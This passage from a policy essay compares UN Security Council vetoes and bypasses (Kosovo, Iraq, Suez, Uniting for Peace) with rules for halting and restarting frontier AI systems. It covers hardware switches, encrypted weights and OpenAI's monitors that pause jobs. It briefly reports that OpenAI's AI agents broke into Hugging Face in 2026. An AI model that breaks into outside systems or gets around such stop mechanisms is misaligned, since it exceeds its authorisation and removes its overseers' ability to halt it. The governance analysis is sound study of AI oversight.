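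Location is another weakness, because half of the project's computing would be in the United States, where American officials could guard the switches or disconnect them. The switches would be least reliable in the data centers that the American government could most easily seize. The plan includes a partial remedy. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and only two-thirds of the founders together could unlock them. If a stop also erased the unlocked copy, nobody could restart the model without six of the nine founders, unless someone had already made another copy.

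### Stop orders from one company

Companies already give stop orders without asking anyone else. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause. The system marks the job as stopped, and a permission check then blocks the job's next request to run the model, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

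If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. Forethought's switches would be stronger if they also stopped by default. A data center would run only while it kept receiving signed permission from the founders, so an official who cut the connection would shut it down. But if it needed permission from all nine founders, a network fault in any one country would also shut it down unnecessarily.

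Some of OpenAI's safeguards can stop a job without a human decision. Monitoring models read a system's reasoning and actions and can pause a job if the risk is high enough. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, covers safeguards from training to release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

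When people do have to decide, it takes far longer than 35 seconds. In its August 2026 statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. An hour might therefore pass before the 35 seconds begin.

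The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In Srebrenica, it fell instead on the people asking for planes, who had to show that they had reached the last resort. But a rule does not guarantee that anyone follows it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop, which gave the company a reason to revise its procedures.

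The company also decides when to resume. In July 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time, giving priority to safety research, and let each resume only once the job met new security requirements. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs and the company's largest planned training run of its kind were still on hold. In September, OpenAI added in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

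This is faster and more detailed than anything in the two international plans. It also shows that a developer will sometimes accept expensive delays without an outside order. But OpenAI loses research time with each stop, and it judges its own evidence when it restarts. If its managers decided that a competitor was too close, they could keep going without any other party's consent. A government or a group of founders could provide that check without slowing the first response. The company could still stop at once, and outsiders could also order a stop it did not want or refuse a restart.

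### Review and restart

The three arrangements answer the main questions about a stop as follows.

| | US–China agreement | Intelsat for AGI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | The technical body | The leaders of each founder | OpenAI's staff and automatic monitors |
| For how long | Thirty days for tighter limits, unless both governments extend them | No limit given | Until OpenAI decides otherwise |
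| Who reviews | The two governments | Nobody named | OpenAI |
| Who may restart | Either government can end tighter limits or veto a pause | No rule | OpenAI |

A good rule would make the first halt easy to order and short. One founder might be able to halt a system for 48 hours if it gave the others its evidence within a day. That leaves no time for the request to pass through several offices, so it should go directly to whoever operates the switch, with copies to every approver. A shared log would also prevent a repeat of 1995, when officials in New York did not know that officials in Sarajevo had turned down two requests.

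The reviewers should be people who did not order the stop and would not lose money or power by confirming it. They may need longer than 48 hours, so the rules must specify what happens to the system in the meantime. The system's owner gains by delaying the review if the system restarts automatically, while the founder that stopped it gains from delay if it stays off. A compromise would be to keep the system off during the review, limit the review to perhaps thirty days, and let essential services run on an older model that everyone has already approved.

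Suppose the nine founders vote independently on a restart, with the same invented probabilities as the five governments in the earlier example (0.9 for approving a safe system and 0.2 for approving a dangerous one). If all nine had to agree, they would refuse to restart a safe system 61% of the time. Combined with the 17% chance of a false stop, that gives roughly a 10% chance each year that a false alarm shuts the project down until someone changes their mind. If only six had to agree, that chance would fall to about 0.14%, or one year in 700, and the founders would still restart only about 0.3% of dangerous systems.

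Letting any founder stop the system and requiring six to restart it would therefore have little downside, at least if the founders judge independently. It would also prevent the United States from restarting the system alone. The protection would be weaker if the founders made the same mistakes, so they should see the reviewers' raw test results as well as the reviewers' conclusion.

Like OpenAI, the founders could approve a restart one use at a time, beginning with the work needed to find out what went wrong. They would also need a rule against repeated stops, since a founder that lost the vote could use its switch again an hour later. The rule could let a founder stop the same system again on its own if it had new evidence, and otherwise require a second founder's support.

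## Kosovo: acting without the Council's approval

NATO had needed the UN's consent to bomb in Bosnia, but less than four years after Srebrenica it bombed Yugoslavia without that consent, to stop Serbian and Yugoslav forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. The United States, Britain and France took part in the bombing. All three were permanent members of the Security Council, but they bypassed it because Russia and China had made clear they would veto the use of force.

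### Demands without authorization

More than 80% of the people in Kosovo, a province of Serbia, were ethnic Albanians. The Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević took away the province's autonomy and dissolved its assembly in 1990. Later in the decade an Albanian guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), began attacking the Serbian police. The police and the Yugoslav army responded with a campaign that also struck civilians. (Yugoslavia by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro.) According to *NATO's 'Humanitarian War' Over Kosovo* (Roberts, 1999), an offensive in the summer of 1998 killed an estimated 1,500 Albanians and drove 300,000 from their homes.

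On September 23, 1998, the Council adopted Resolution 1199 with fourteen votes in favor and China abstaining, as the United Nations reported in *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998). The resolution demanded a ceasefire and told Yugoslavia to withdraw the units it was using against civilians. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures, and said it would consider further steps if the parties did not comply. But it did not authorize anyone to use force, and Russia, which voted in favor, stressed this at the time.

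NATO made the threat that the Council had left out. By mid-October NATO's members had authorized air strikes, to begin unless Yugoslav forces pulled back within 96 hours. Milošević then agreed with an American envoy, Richard Holbrooke, to reduce his forces and admit up to 2,000 unarmed monitors. On October 24 the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 1203 without mentioning the threat that had produced it. Russia and China abstained. Russia called on NATO to cancel its decision on air strikes immediately, and China said that nobody should read the resolution as authorizing force or the threat of it.

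The deal soon broke down. In *The Kosovo Crisis*, a legal history, Franchini and Tzanakopoulos describe how the KLA stepped up its attacks as Yugoslav troops left, and how the troops returned in large numbers by January with tanks and heavy artillery. On January 15, 1999, the troops killed 45 people in the village of Račak.

Western governments and Russia then convened peace talks at Rambouillet, near Paris. The Western draft offered Kosovo autonomy under the protection of a NATO-led force and required Yugoslav forces to leave. According to Milano's *Security Council Action in the Balkans* (2003), the draft also raised the possibility of a referendum on independence after three years. An appendix would have given NATO troops free access to all of Yugoslavia. The Kosovo Albanians accepted the draft, but the Yugoslav government refused it.

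### A veto that nobody cast

No government asked the Council to vote on a draft authorizing NATO to attack. According to Roberts, a vote would have shown respect for the UN and made Russia and China oppose the intervention in public. But a veto would have made it harder to win public support for the war, and the debate might have exposed divisions within NATO. Western governments gave more weight to these risks.

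Russia and China therefore blocked authorization with a pocket veto. Because NATO's governments avoided a vote, nobody knows how many of the other thirteen members would have voted for an attack. A draft with fourteen votes in favor and one veto would have left NATO in a stronger political position than a draft with eight votes, which would have failed even without a veto.

NATO's members instead used the alliance's own procedure, which required the consent of all 19, so any one of them could have stopped the operation. On paper this was stricter than the Council's rule of nine votes out of fifteen. Greece came closest to blocking the operation, as it refused to take part, repeatedly asked for the bombing to stop and openly considered using its veto, but it never used it.

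Still, nineteen approvals from allies are weaker evidence than nineteen independent judgments. Roberts thinks that shame over their failures in Bosnia united NATO's members, and that no government wanted to be the first to dissent. Nineteen vetoes blocked little among like-minded governments, as Tsebelis's model would predict. The governments most opposed to the war had no vote in NATO.

NATO never published a full legal argument. Its secretary general, George Robertson, later said the members had considered Yugoslavia's failure to obey the Council, the UN Secretary-General's warnings of a humanitarian disaster, and the threat to the region. They had also considered that the Council was unlikely to pass another resolution soon, so an expected veto was one of the reasons for acting without approval. Any party that expects to lose a vote could reason the same way, so an expected veto is not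 enough to tell a justified bypass from a refusal to accept "no".

The bombing began on March 24. NATO ruled out a ground invasion at the start, and many officials expected Milošević to give in within days, but the campaign lasted eleven weeks. By the end, NATO was using 912 aircraft, and its combined force of aircraft and ships was almost three times its initial size. Its pilots flew 37,465 sorties, and none died in combat. Bombs also struck passenger trains, buses and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On June 3, Milošević accepted peace terms brought by envoys from Russia and the European Union, and NATO suspended the bombing a week later.

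### What the Council did afterwards

Two days into the war, Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution calling the attack a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanding that it stop at once. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it and the other twelve members voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999). India's representative complained of three vetoes, but Canada's corrected him, because a draft with only three votes in favor would have failed anyway.

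Five of the opponents were NATO members, so the draft needed the votes of nine of the other ten members to pass. It won three, with Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia voting against it. Miller (1999), in *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses*, reported that the scale of the defeat surprised many diplomats.

Some of the seven voted against the draft even though they had reservations about NATO's action. Malaysia said that force should be a last resort and should have the Council's approval, but objected that the draft ignored the violence in Kosovo. Slovenia would also have preferred authorization, but its representative argued that the Charter gives the Council primary, not exclusive, responsibility for peace, and that Belgrade's attacks on civilians had made the war inevitable. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos count Gabon and Argentina among the states that opposed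 the bombing on March 24, yet both states voted against the draft two days later.

The rejection also did not legally authorize NATO's action, since only an adopted resolution could have done that. Roberts calls the defeated draft a "crumb of legal comfort" for NATO and notes that NATO's leaders rarely mentioned it.

Even a draft resolution with much more support would not have stopped the bombing, because the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed it. By attacking first, NATO had changed which side gained from a deadlock. Before the war, Russia and China could block an order against Belgrade, but once the bombing had begun, the Western permanent members could block an order to stop it.

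On June 10 the Council adopted Resolution 1244, with only China abstaining. The resolution welcomed Yugoslavia's acceptance of the peace terms, put the province under UN administration and authorized an international military force, which gave NATO's troops authority to be in Kosovo from that day. But it neither condemned nor approved the eleven weeks of bombing, as Franchini and Tzanakopoulos point out. The omission is weak evidence that the Council accepted the bombing, because Western members would have vetoed any text condemning the war, and Russia or China would probably have vetoed any text approving it.

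Milano goes further and questions whether the Council could lawfully endorse the settlement. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement is void if one side obtained it by using force in violation of the Charter's principles. The military agreement that ended the war fits that description if the bombing was illegal. Milano accepts that the Council could have replaced the agreement with its own measures, but not that it could adopt an agreement obtained by unlawful force. Few governments shared these doubts in 1999. Even states that had condemned the bombing welcomed the resolution because it brought the matter back to the Council.

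NATO made concessions to return to the Council. The UN received the central role in governing Kosovo, Russia had a better chance of joining the military force, and NATO dropped its demand for access to all of Yugoslavia. NATO could bomb without the Council, but it wanted the Council's authority for the long occupation that followed, so Russia's consent regained some of its value.

### Whether the bombing made the expulsions worse

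The humanitarian case for the war depends partly on how it affected the people it was meant to protect. When the UN refugee agency suspended its work in Kosovo on March 23, it estimated that over 260,000 people were displaced inside the province, over 100,000 elsewhere in the region and over 100,000 farther away. According to NATO, almost a million people left Kosovo during the bombing and another half a million were displaced within it. If Kosovo had roughly two million people, as British statements at the time implied, that would be about three-quarters of the population. Serbian police, soldiers and paramilitaries also killed thousands of Albanians.

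NATO governments argued that the expulsions would have happened anyway, saying that Belgrade had already begun a plan called Operation Horseshoe to drive out the Albanians. Roberts accepted in 1999 that later evidence might confirm this, but doubted that the expulsions would have been as fast or as vicious without the bombing. Wars inflame hatred and let governments act in secret, and the worst ethnic cleansing of the twentieth century took place during or just after major wars. Many refugees also believed that Serbian forces were taking revenge on them because those forces could not hit NATO.

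The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel of experts set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister, took an intermediate view in *The Kosovo Report* (2000). It found that NATO had not provoked the attacks on civilians, but that the bombing created an environment that made them feasible. On this view, Belgrade was responsible for the expulsions, but NATO still had to consider how Belgrade would probably react.

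NATO had some warning that Serbian troops might take revenge on Albanians. On the day the bombing began, a member of the British parliament's defense committee asked Robertson, then defense minister, how NATO would protect them if that happened. He had no plan to offer. NATO had no soldiers in Kosovo, its leaders had ruled out an invasion, and the international monitors had just left. Yugoslav forces had no ground attack to prepare for, so they could concentrate on expelling people.

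The bombing probably made the expulsions faster and larger in the short run, but the war may still have done more good than harm. The refugees could return after Yugoslav forces left, and without the war, repression might have continued for years. Roberts cites a reporter who visited Kosovo that July and met no Albanians who thought NATO had been wrong, even though the war had been far bloodier than they expected. But this argument for the war depends on how it ended, which nobody could have known in March.

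### The arguments over legality

The Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defense or with the Council's authorization. Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member, so self-defense did not apply. NATO's members relied instead on the 1998 resolutions, on a right to intervene for humanitarian reasons, or on both.

France relied mainly on the resolutions. Its foreign ministry argued that Yugoslavia had defied the Council's binding demands under Chapter VII and that force had therefore become inevitable. The Dutch representative told the Council that NATO's action followed directly from Resolution 1203. The wording of the resolutions is strong evidence against this argument. The Council had authorized force in Somalia and Haiti by letting states use "all necessary means", but none of its three 1998 resolutions on Kosovo included that phrase. The Council also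 promised to consider additional measures, which reserved the next decision for itself. Russia and China had said at the time that they were not approving force.

Reading such resolutions broadly would also discourage compromise. If Russia had known that its vote for Resolution 1199 would be used as grounds for war, it would have had a reason to veto the demands as well. The same problem could arise in an AI agreement if one government treated joint approval of a training run as consent to deploy the resulting model. To prevent this, each approval could state which later steps need separate approval.

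Britain relied mainly on humanitarian necessity. In October 1998 its foreign office sent the other NATO governments a note arguing that force could be lawful without the Council's approval if three conditions held. There had to be convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole, of extreme and large-scale humanitarian distress. There had to be no other practicable way to save lives, and the force had to be necessary, proportionate and limited to that aim. Belgium later made a similar argument at the International Court of Justice, but also relied on the resolutions.

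The British conditions were demanding, but the note did not say who would decide whether they had been met, and in practice the intervening governments did. In September 1999, foreign ministers of the Group of 77, which represented 132 mostly developing countries, declared that the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention" had no basis in the UN Charter or international law.

Russia and China had the clearer legal case. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's representative, cited Article 2(4), which prohibits force, and Article 53, which bars regional organizations from enforcement action without the Council's authorization. China added that Kosovo was an internal matter for Yugoslavia, which was harder to defend because the Council had already declared the situation a threat to regional peace. Both governments explained why NATO should stop more convincingly than they explained how anyone else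 would protect the Albanians. The Dutch representative accused Russia of undermining pressure on Belgrade at every critical moment.

No court settled the dispute. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members, but the International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction, though it said it was profoundly concerned about the use of force and that the war raised very serious legal issues. On the first day of the bombing, Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted that force may sometimes be legitimate in the pursuit of peace, but insisted that the Council should be involved in any decision to use it (*Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement*, United Nations, 1999).

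### Illegal, but how serious

According to Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, most legal scholars concluded that the war was unlawful, though Roberts thought it was far from an unambiguous violation. The harder disagreement was over what the breach should mean for later cases. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It considered the war illegal because the Council had not approved it, and named Russia's rigid commitment to a veto as the major factor that had forced NATO to act without approval.

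Bruno Simma, a German international lawyer, argued in *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* (1999) that only "a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. He worried less about a single breach for such convincing reasons than about a general policy of acting without the Council, which he thought would undermine the whole system of collective security. In his view, NATO could reduce the damage by explaining what made Kosovo unusual, and several governments tried to do this. Germany said that its decision must not become a precedent, and France's foreign minister called the case an exception.

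Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge at the UN's war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, agreed that NATO had broken the law but disputed that the breach was small. In *Ex iniuria ius oritur* (1999), he noted that states using force unlawfully had usually claimed self-defense, whereas NATO's members offered no justification based on the Charter. He also doubted that calling the war an exception would keep it from becoming a precedent, and asked what would restrain other states that believed their own case warranted force once powerful states had found they could escape the Charter's limits.

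Cassese still thought the war morally justified, and proposed conditions under which the law might one day allow similar action. States could use force only against a government that refused to cooperate with international bodies and was either committing crimes against humanity that cost hundreds or thousands of lives or unable to stop them. They could act only after disagreement among the permanent members had paralyzed the Council and peaceful means had failed. A group of states would have to make the decision, not one dominant power with a client or an ally, and most UN members would have to support it or at least not oppose it. The force would have to be proportionate and end once the atrocities did.

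The requirement that most UN members not object is the most useful addition to the British list, because it gives outsiders a way to reject the intervening states' judgment. It is also hard to apply without a vote, and because the General Assembly held none on Kosovo, supporters and critics of the intervention could both claim wide support. Cassese believed that Kosovo met the requirement, since the Russian draft had lost heavily and no state had asked for an urgent meeting of the Assembly. But Franchini and Tzanakopoulos judge that the overwhelming majority of responses from states and organizations were critical. The Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, called for an immediate end to all hostilities without naming NATO.

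### How others used the precedent

Britain later applied its 1998 argument to Syria. In 2013 the government published almost the same three conditions to justify a possible strike after a chemical attack near Damascus, but parliament voted against taking part. In April 2018 Britain joined the United States and France in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites and relied on the conditions again. Russia asked the Security Council to condemn the strikes, and again only three members voted in favour, though this time eight voted against and four abstained. At least one government had therefore made its Kosovo argument a repeated legal position, which Simma had warned against.

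Russia cited Kosovo too, though mostly its independence rather than the bombing. In 2007, Western governments abandoned a draft resolution on supervised independence for Kosovo because Russia would have vetoed it. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 without the Council's approval, and the United States and most of its allies recognized it. Serbia and Russia objected that Resolution 1244 had reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity.

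In August 2008, Russia went to war with Georgia over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. It said it was stopping a genocide and defending its peacekeepers. Later that month, it recognized South Ossetia and another breakaway region, Abkhazia. President Dmitry Medvedev argued that after Kosovo, nobody could tell the Ossetians and Abkhazians that independence was not for them. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo again in March 2014, when Russia annexed the Ukrainian region of Crimea. He also cited the International Court of Justice's 2010 advisory opinion that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law.

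| | Kosovo, 1999 | Georgia, 2008 | Crimea, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the intervention | 19 NATO members | Russia | Russia |
| Harm beforehand | About 1,500 dead in one offensive; over 460,000 people displaced by March 1999 | Georgian assault on South Ossetia's capital; Russia first claimed 2,000 civilian deaths and later counted 162 | No comparable killing or displacement |
| Security Council | Condemnation failed, 3 votes to 12 | No resolution on the fighting | Draft against the referendum won 13 votes; Russia vetoed it |
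| Control of the territory | UN administration for nine years, then a declaration of independence | Russian recognition within three weeks | Russian annexation within a month |

The comparison with Georgia holds in part. Civilians were in danger, and an inquiry commissioned by the European Union found in 2009 that Georgia's assault on the South Ossetian capital had begun the open war. But the inquiry rejected the claim of genocide and concluded that much of Russia's advance into Georgia went beyond reasonable defense. Before Russia acted, no second international body had examined its claim.

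The parallel with Crimea is much weaker. Russia faced no humanitarian emergency there, took the territory for itself, and organized the referendum while its troops were in control. The court's opinion also supports Russia's case less than Putin suggested, because the judges considered only whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful. They did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to secede, and said nothing to permit one state to annex part of another.

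Russia still had a point about procedure. Western governments had twice gone ahead in Kosovo when they could not get the Council's approval, and had then insisted that nobody else could rely on the case. They could not stop others from doing so, as Cassese had expected. Kosovo probably did not cause the Russian interventions, since Russia had its own strategic reasons in both places, but it gave Russia an answer to Western criticism. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 had also weakened that criticism.

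### What made the bypass possible

NATO had its own aircraft, bases and money, so no step of the campaign depended on the UN. Yugoslavia could hardly strike back. It had no nuclear weapons, and Russia protested but did not fight on Yugoslavia's side. Cassese warned that a similar intervention could start an extremely dangerous war if it offended a permanent member too deeply.

NATO's consensus also substituted for the Council's approval, letting governments present the war as the decision of nineteen democracies rather than of Washington. The harm was urgent, and people could see it on television. The Council had described an "impending humanitarian catastrophe", so NATO did not have to rely only on its own evidence. Because most Council members were unwilling to condemn the war, the Western powers did not have to cast an embarrassing veto.

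These conditions were not equally necessary. In Crimea, Russia had the means and a veto but no credible emergency, no second body and no friendly majority, and it kept the territory anyway. A state can therefore bypass the Council with power alone. The other conditions affect whether other states will tolerate its doing so, and whether the Council will later help manage the result, as it did in Kosovo.

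A government blocked under an AI agreement would often be able to act anyway. If China refused to approve an American training run under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the chips would still be in American data centers. A flexHEG could prevent the run, because the chips would not work without the required signatures. Stopping a foreign system would be harder than running one's own. The United States and China might be able to sabotage each other's data centers, but unlike Yugoslavia, each could retaliate.

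The United States could also find a second body more easily than China could. Allies such as the founders in Forethought's plan might endorse its decision, although their dependence on American technology would make their approval less convincing. Providing evidence of urgent harm would often be harder than finding a second body. In Kosovo, hundreds of thousands of refugees were hard to deny, but the main sign of a dangerous AI system might be a test result that only its developer had seen. A government that wanted to go ahead with a blocked system would probably claim that a rival was about to build one first, and the rival could make the same claim.

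A council of only the United States and China would have no majority to condemn a bypass or to reject a condemnation. Each government would accuse the other, and countries without a vote would have to decide which to believe. If inspectors from several countries had access to the same evidence beforehand, a government facing a genuine emergency could show them that it was real, and a government without one would find it harder to claim that its case was like Kosovo.

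## Procedures for getting around a veto

NATO's governments bypassed the Security Council in 1999, but other governments facing a veto have tried to stay within the UN's rules. Some took the matter to the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto. Others argued that an old Council resolution already allowed what they wanted to do. Still others have tried to attach consequences to vetoes so that permanent members cast fewer of them.

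### Korea and Uniting for Peace

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because the Chinese government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to act. On June 27 it recommended, by exactly seven votes, that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. In July it asked the states sending troops to put them under American command. The Soviet Union called these decisions illegal because it had not consented to them, but the other members treated its absence as an abstention.

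The Soviet boycott of the UN Security Council in 1950 let the other members pass resolutions on Korea. The Soviet delegate returned in August and vetoed an American draft on Korea the following month. A boycott can also block decisions. If a flexHEG scheme needs every approver's signature, a government can stop new rules just by staying away, so an AI agreement should specify what an absence means.

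With the Soviet Union back on the Security Council, the United States turned to the General Assembly, where it could count on a large majority. On November 3, 1950, the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution by 52 votes to five. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force in the last two cases. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours at the request of nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's vote to request a session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly's recommendations need the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

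According to Security Council Report, the Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly has invoked it five times. The Assembly has recommended force only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN action in Korea. Scholars disagree about whether that recommendation did more than endorse what the Council had already decided.

The procedure also gives the Assembly no new powers. It was more useful in 1950, when the Assembly met for only part of the year and was not supposed to make recommendations on disputes before the Council. Both limits have since weakened, so the procedure is now mainly useful for bringing governments together quickly and drawing attention to a crisis.

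### Suez, Hungary and Ukraine

In October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution in the UN Security Council calling on Israel to withdraw. The next day the Council voted to send the matter to the General Assembly. Britain and France voted against this too, but the vote was procedural, so they could not veto it, and the proposal passed with the minimum of seven votes.

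The Assembly called for a ceasefire on November 2. Two days later, following a Canadian proposal, it asked the Secretary-General to plan a UN force. Britain and France stopped fighting that week, and the first UN troops arrived in Egypt on November 15. The force let the invaders leave without appearing to hand the area straight back to the Egyptian army. American pressure probably mattered more, because Britain was running short of reserves and the United States would not help it defend the pound until it agreed to withdraw.

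That same week, the Soviet Union sent its army to crush an uprising in Hungary. The Council again sent the matter to the Assembly after a veto, and the Assembly again told the invading country to withdraw. But no government was willing to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union. The Soviet troops stayed, and Hungary's new government refused to admit UN observers.

| | Suez, 1956 | Hungary, 1956 | Ukraine, 2022 |
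|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote to involve the Assembly | 7 to 2, with 2 abstentions | 10 to 1 | 11 to 1, with 3 abstentions |
| Assembly vote on its first demand | 64 to 5, with 6 abstentions | 50 to 8, with 15 abstentions | 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions |
| Pressure on the invader | American financial pressure | Mostly condemnation | Western sanctions and arms for Ukraine |
| Result | British and French troops left by late December, Israeli troops by March | Soviet troops stayed | Russia kept fighting |

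The size of the Assembly's majority was therefore a poor predictor of the result. The demand on Suez had the best result even though the demand on Ukraine received the most votes.

By February 2026 the UN General Assembly had adopted ten resolutions in its emergency session on Ukraine. None could legally require Russia to stop the war, and the tenth, adopted on the fourth anniversary of the invasion, still called for a ceasefire. Ukraine's main resolution in March 2022 received 141 votes, but its main resolution in February 2025 received 93, and the United States voted against it.

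Two of the resolutions had practical effects. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia's membership rights in the UN Human Rights Council, which it could do directly because it elects the members. It also recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate organization, set one up in 2023. The register records claims but cannot make Russia pay them.

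The same limit applied to Palestine. After the United States vetoed Palestine's application for UN membership in April 2024, the Assembly gave it more rights in Assembly proceedings but could not admit it as a member, because the Charter requires the Council's recommendation.

### Peacekeepers without the Council

The Suez force set a precedent that could matter for Western Sahara, where a Russian veto ended the UN mission in October 2026. Gaston argues that the Assembly should use its own authority to preserve some of the mission's work. United Nations University's *Could the General Assembly authorize peacekeepers to address ongoing crises?* reports that the Assembly has previously created missions, changed the tasks of missions the Council had set up, and given a mission's work to another body. In Lebanon in 1958 and the Congo in 1961, it changed mandates when the Council was too divided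 to do so, and the Council later accepted the changes. In the 1990s, a special office took over the tasks of a lapsed Council mission in Afghanistan.

A mission created by the Assembly needs the consent of the country where it operates. Egypt accepted the Suez force, but Israel never allowed it on its side of the border. When Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, the force left, and war broke out within weeks. Members may also refuse to pay for a mission, as the Soviet Union did with the Suez force, even after the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the cost was a UN expense.

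Morocco would probably not consent to a new observer force in Western Sahara, since it controls most of the territory and welcomed the end of the old mission. Extending that mission would have been easier before it began to close. A small office that reported on the ceasefire and kept both sides in contact looks more realistic because it could do much of its work from outside the territory, but it would see less than the old mission's 160 military observers did.

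### Old resolutions and the invasion of Iraq

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 without a new Council resolution, arguing that three earlier ones were enough. In Resolution 678 of 1990, after Iraq had occupied Kuwait, the Council let states use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In Resolution 687 of 1991, it set the terms of a ceasefire, including Iraq's disarmament. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, all fifteen members declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The two governments argued that Iraq's breach had ended the ceasefire's protection and revived the 1990 permission to use force.

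This argument had more support in the Council's resolutions than the one over Kosovo, where the Council had never authorized "all necessary means". It also had a precedent from January 1993, when American, British and French planes bombed Iraq and the UN Secretary-General said that Resolution 678 gave them a mandate.

Critics replied that the permission had served its main purpose when Kuwait was freed. They argued that because the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire, it should decide whether the ceasefire was over, not individual members. Resolution 1441 also provided for the Council to meet to consider any further breach. When the Council adopted it, the American ambassador said it contained no "hidden triggers" for force, and the British ambassador said there was no "automaticity". France, Russia and China recorded the same understanding. But the American ambassador also said the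 resolution would not stop a state from acting if the Council failed to act, so the two sides voted for the same text but disagreed about what would happen next.

The invading governments' conduct further weakened their case. With Spain, they proposed another resolution in February 2003, then abandoned it in March after France promised to vote against it. They blamed the French threat, but only Bulgaria had openly supported the draft besides its three sponsors, so it was well short of the nine votes it needed. Britain's attorney general had advised on March 7 that a further resolution would be the safest legal course, though he thought there was a reasonable case that one wasn't required. Ten days later he told parliament that the existing resolutions were enough, without repeating his reservations.

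Reading the old resolutions broadly gave the two governments an argument to use at home, but it persuaded few others. Secretary-General Kofi Annan said in 2004 that the invasion was illegal under the Charter. In 2016, a British public inquiry took no position on legality but concluded that Britain had undermined the Council's authority. As in Kosovo, the Council helped manage the aftermath. In May 2003 it recognized the invaders as occupying powers without approving the war.

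Broad readings may also lead to more vetoes. In March 2011 Russia and China abstained when the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia cited Libya when it vetoed a draft on Syria that October. It also had an ally to protect in Syria, so Libya was probably not its only reason.

An AI agreement could reduce this risk by setting an end date for any permission to use coercion, such as disrupting a data center, and by naming the body that decides whether a breach has occurred. Permission to use coercion should expire, and inspection mandates should not, so that a deadlock doesn't benefit a government that threatens the others.

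### Debates after a veto

Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and the sponsors included the United States, Britain and France. Security Council Report suggests that these three gave up little by supporting it. Britain and France had long since stopped using the veto, and the Assembly already discussed many American vetoes in its emergency session on the Palestinian territories. The state that cast the veto may speak first in the debate but does not have to explain itself. Up to early 2026, every such state had chosen to speak.

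Security Council Report finds that the rule has made veto use more transparent but has not reduced it. Permanent members blocked roughly three drafts a year from 2015 until the rule began, and have blocked about five a year since, counting amendments. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, so the figures do not show that the rule backfired. It might have prevented a few vetoes, but any effect was too small to offset the growing divisions among the permanent members.

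A debate could in principle lead to a resolution, but Gaston found that neither of the two debates held under the rule in the Assembly's 2025–26 session produced one. After the April 2026 veto of a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the Assembly's president invited members to propose resolutions of their own. Members suggested several steps the Assembly had taken in other conflicts, such as calling for restraint and sending envoys, but the Assembly adopted nothing. Gaston thinks the Assembly, like the Council, may have missed an opportunity.

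Even an apparent success is hard to attribute to the rule. In a July 2022 debate, Denmark told the Assembly that the collective voice of the Council's ten elected members may have helped save the Syria aid mechanism after a Russian veto. But the Council had reached its compromise nine days before the debate began. The prospect of a debate might have encouraged Russia to settle, but so might the needs of the people receiving aid or the elected members' bargaining.

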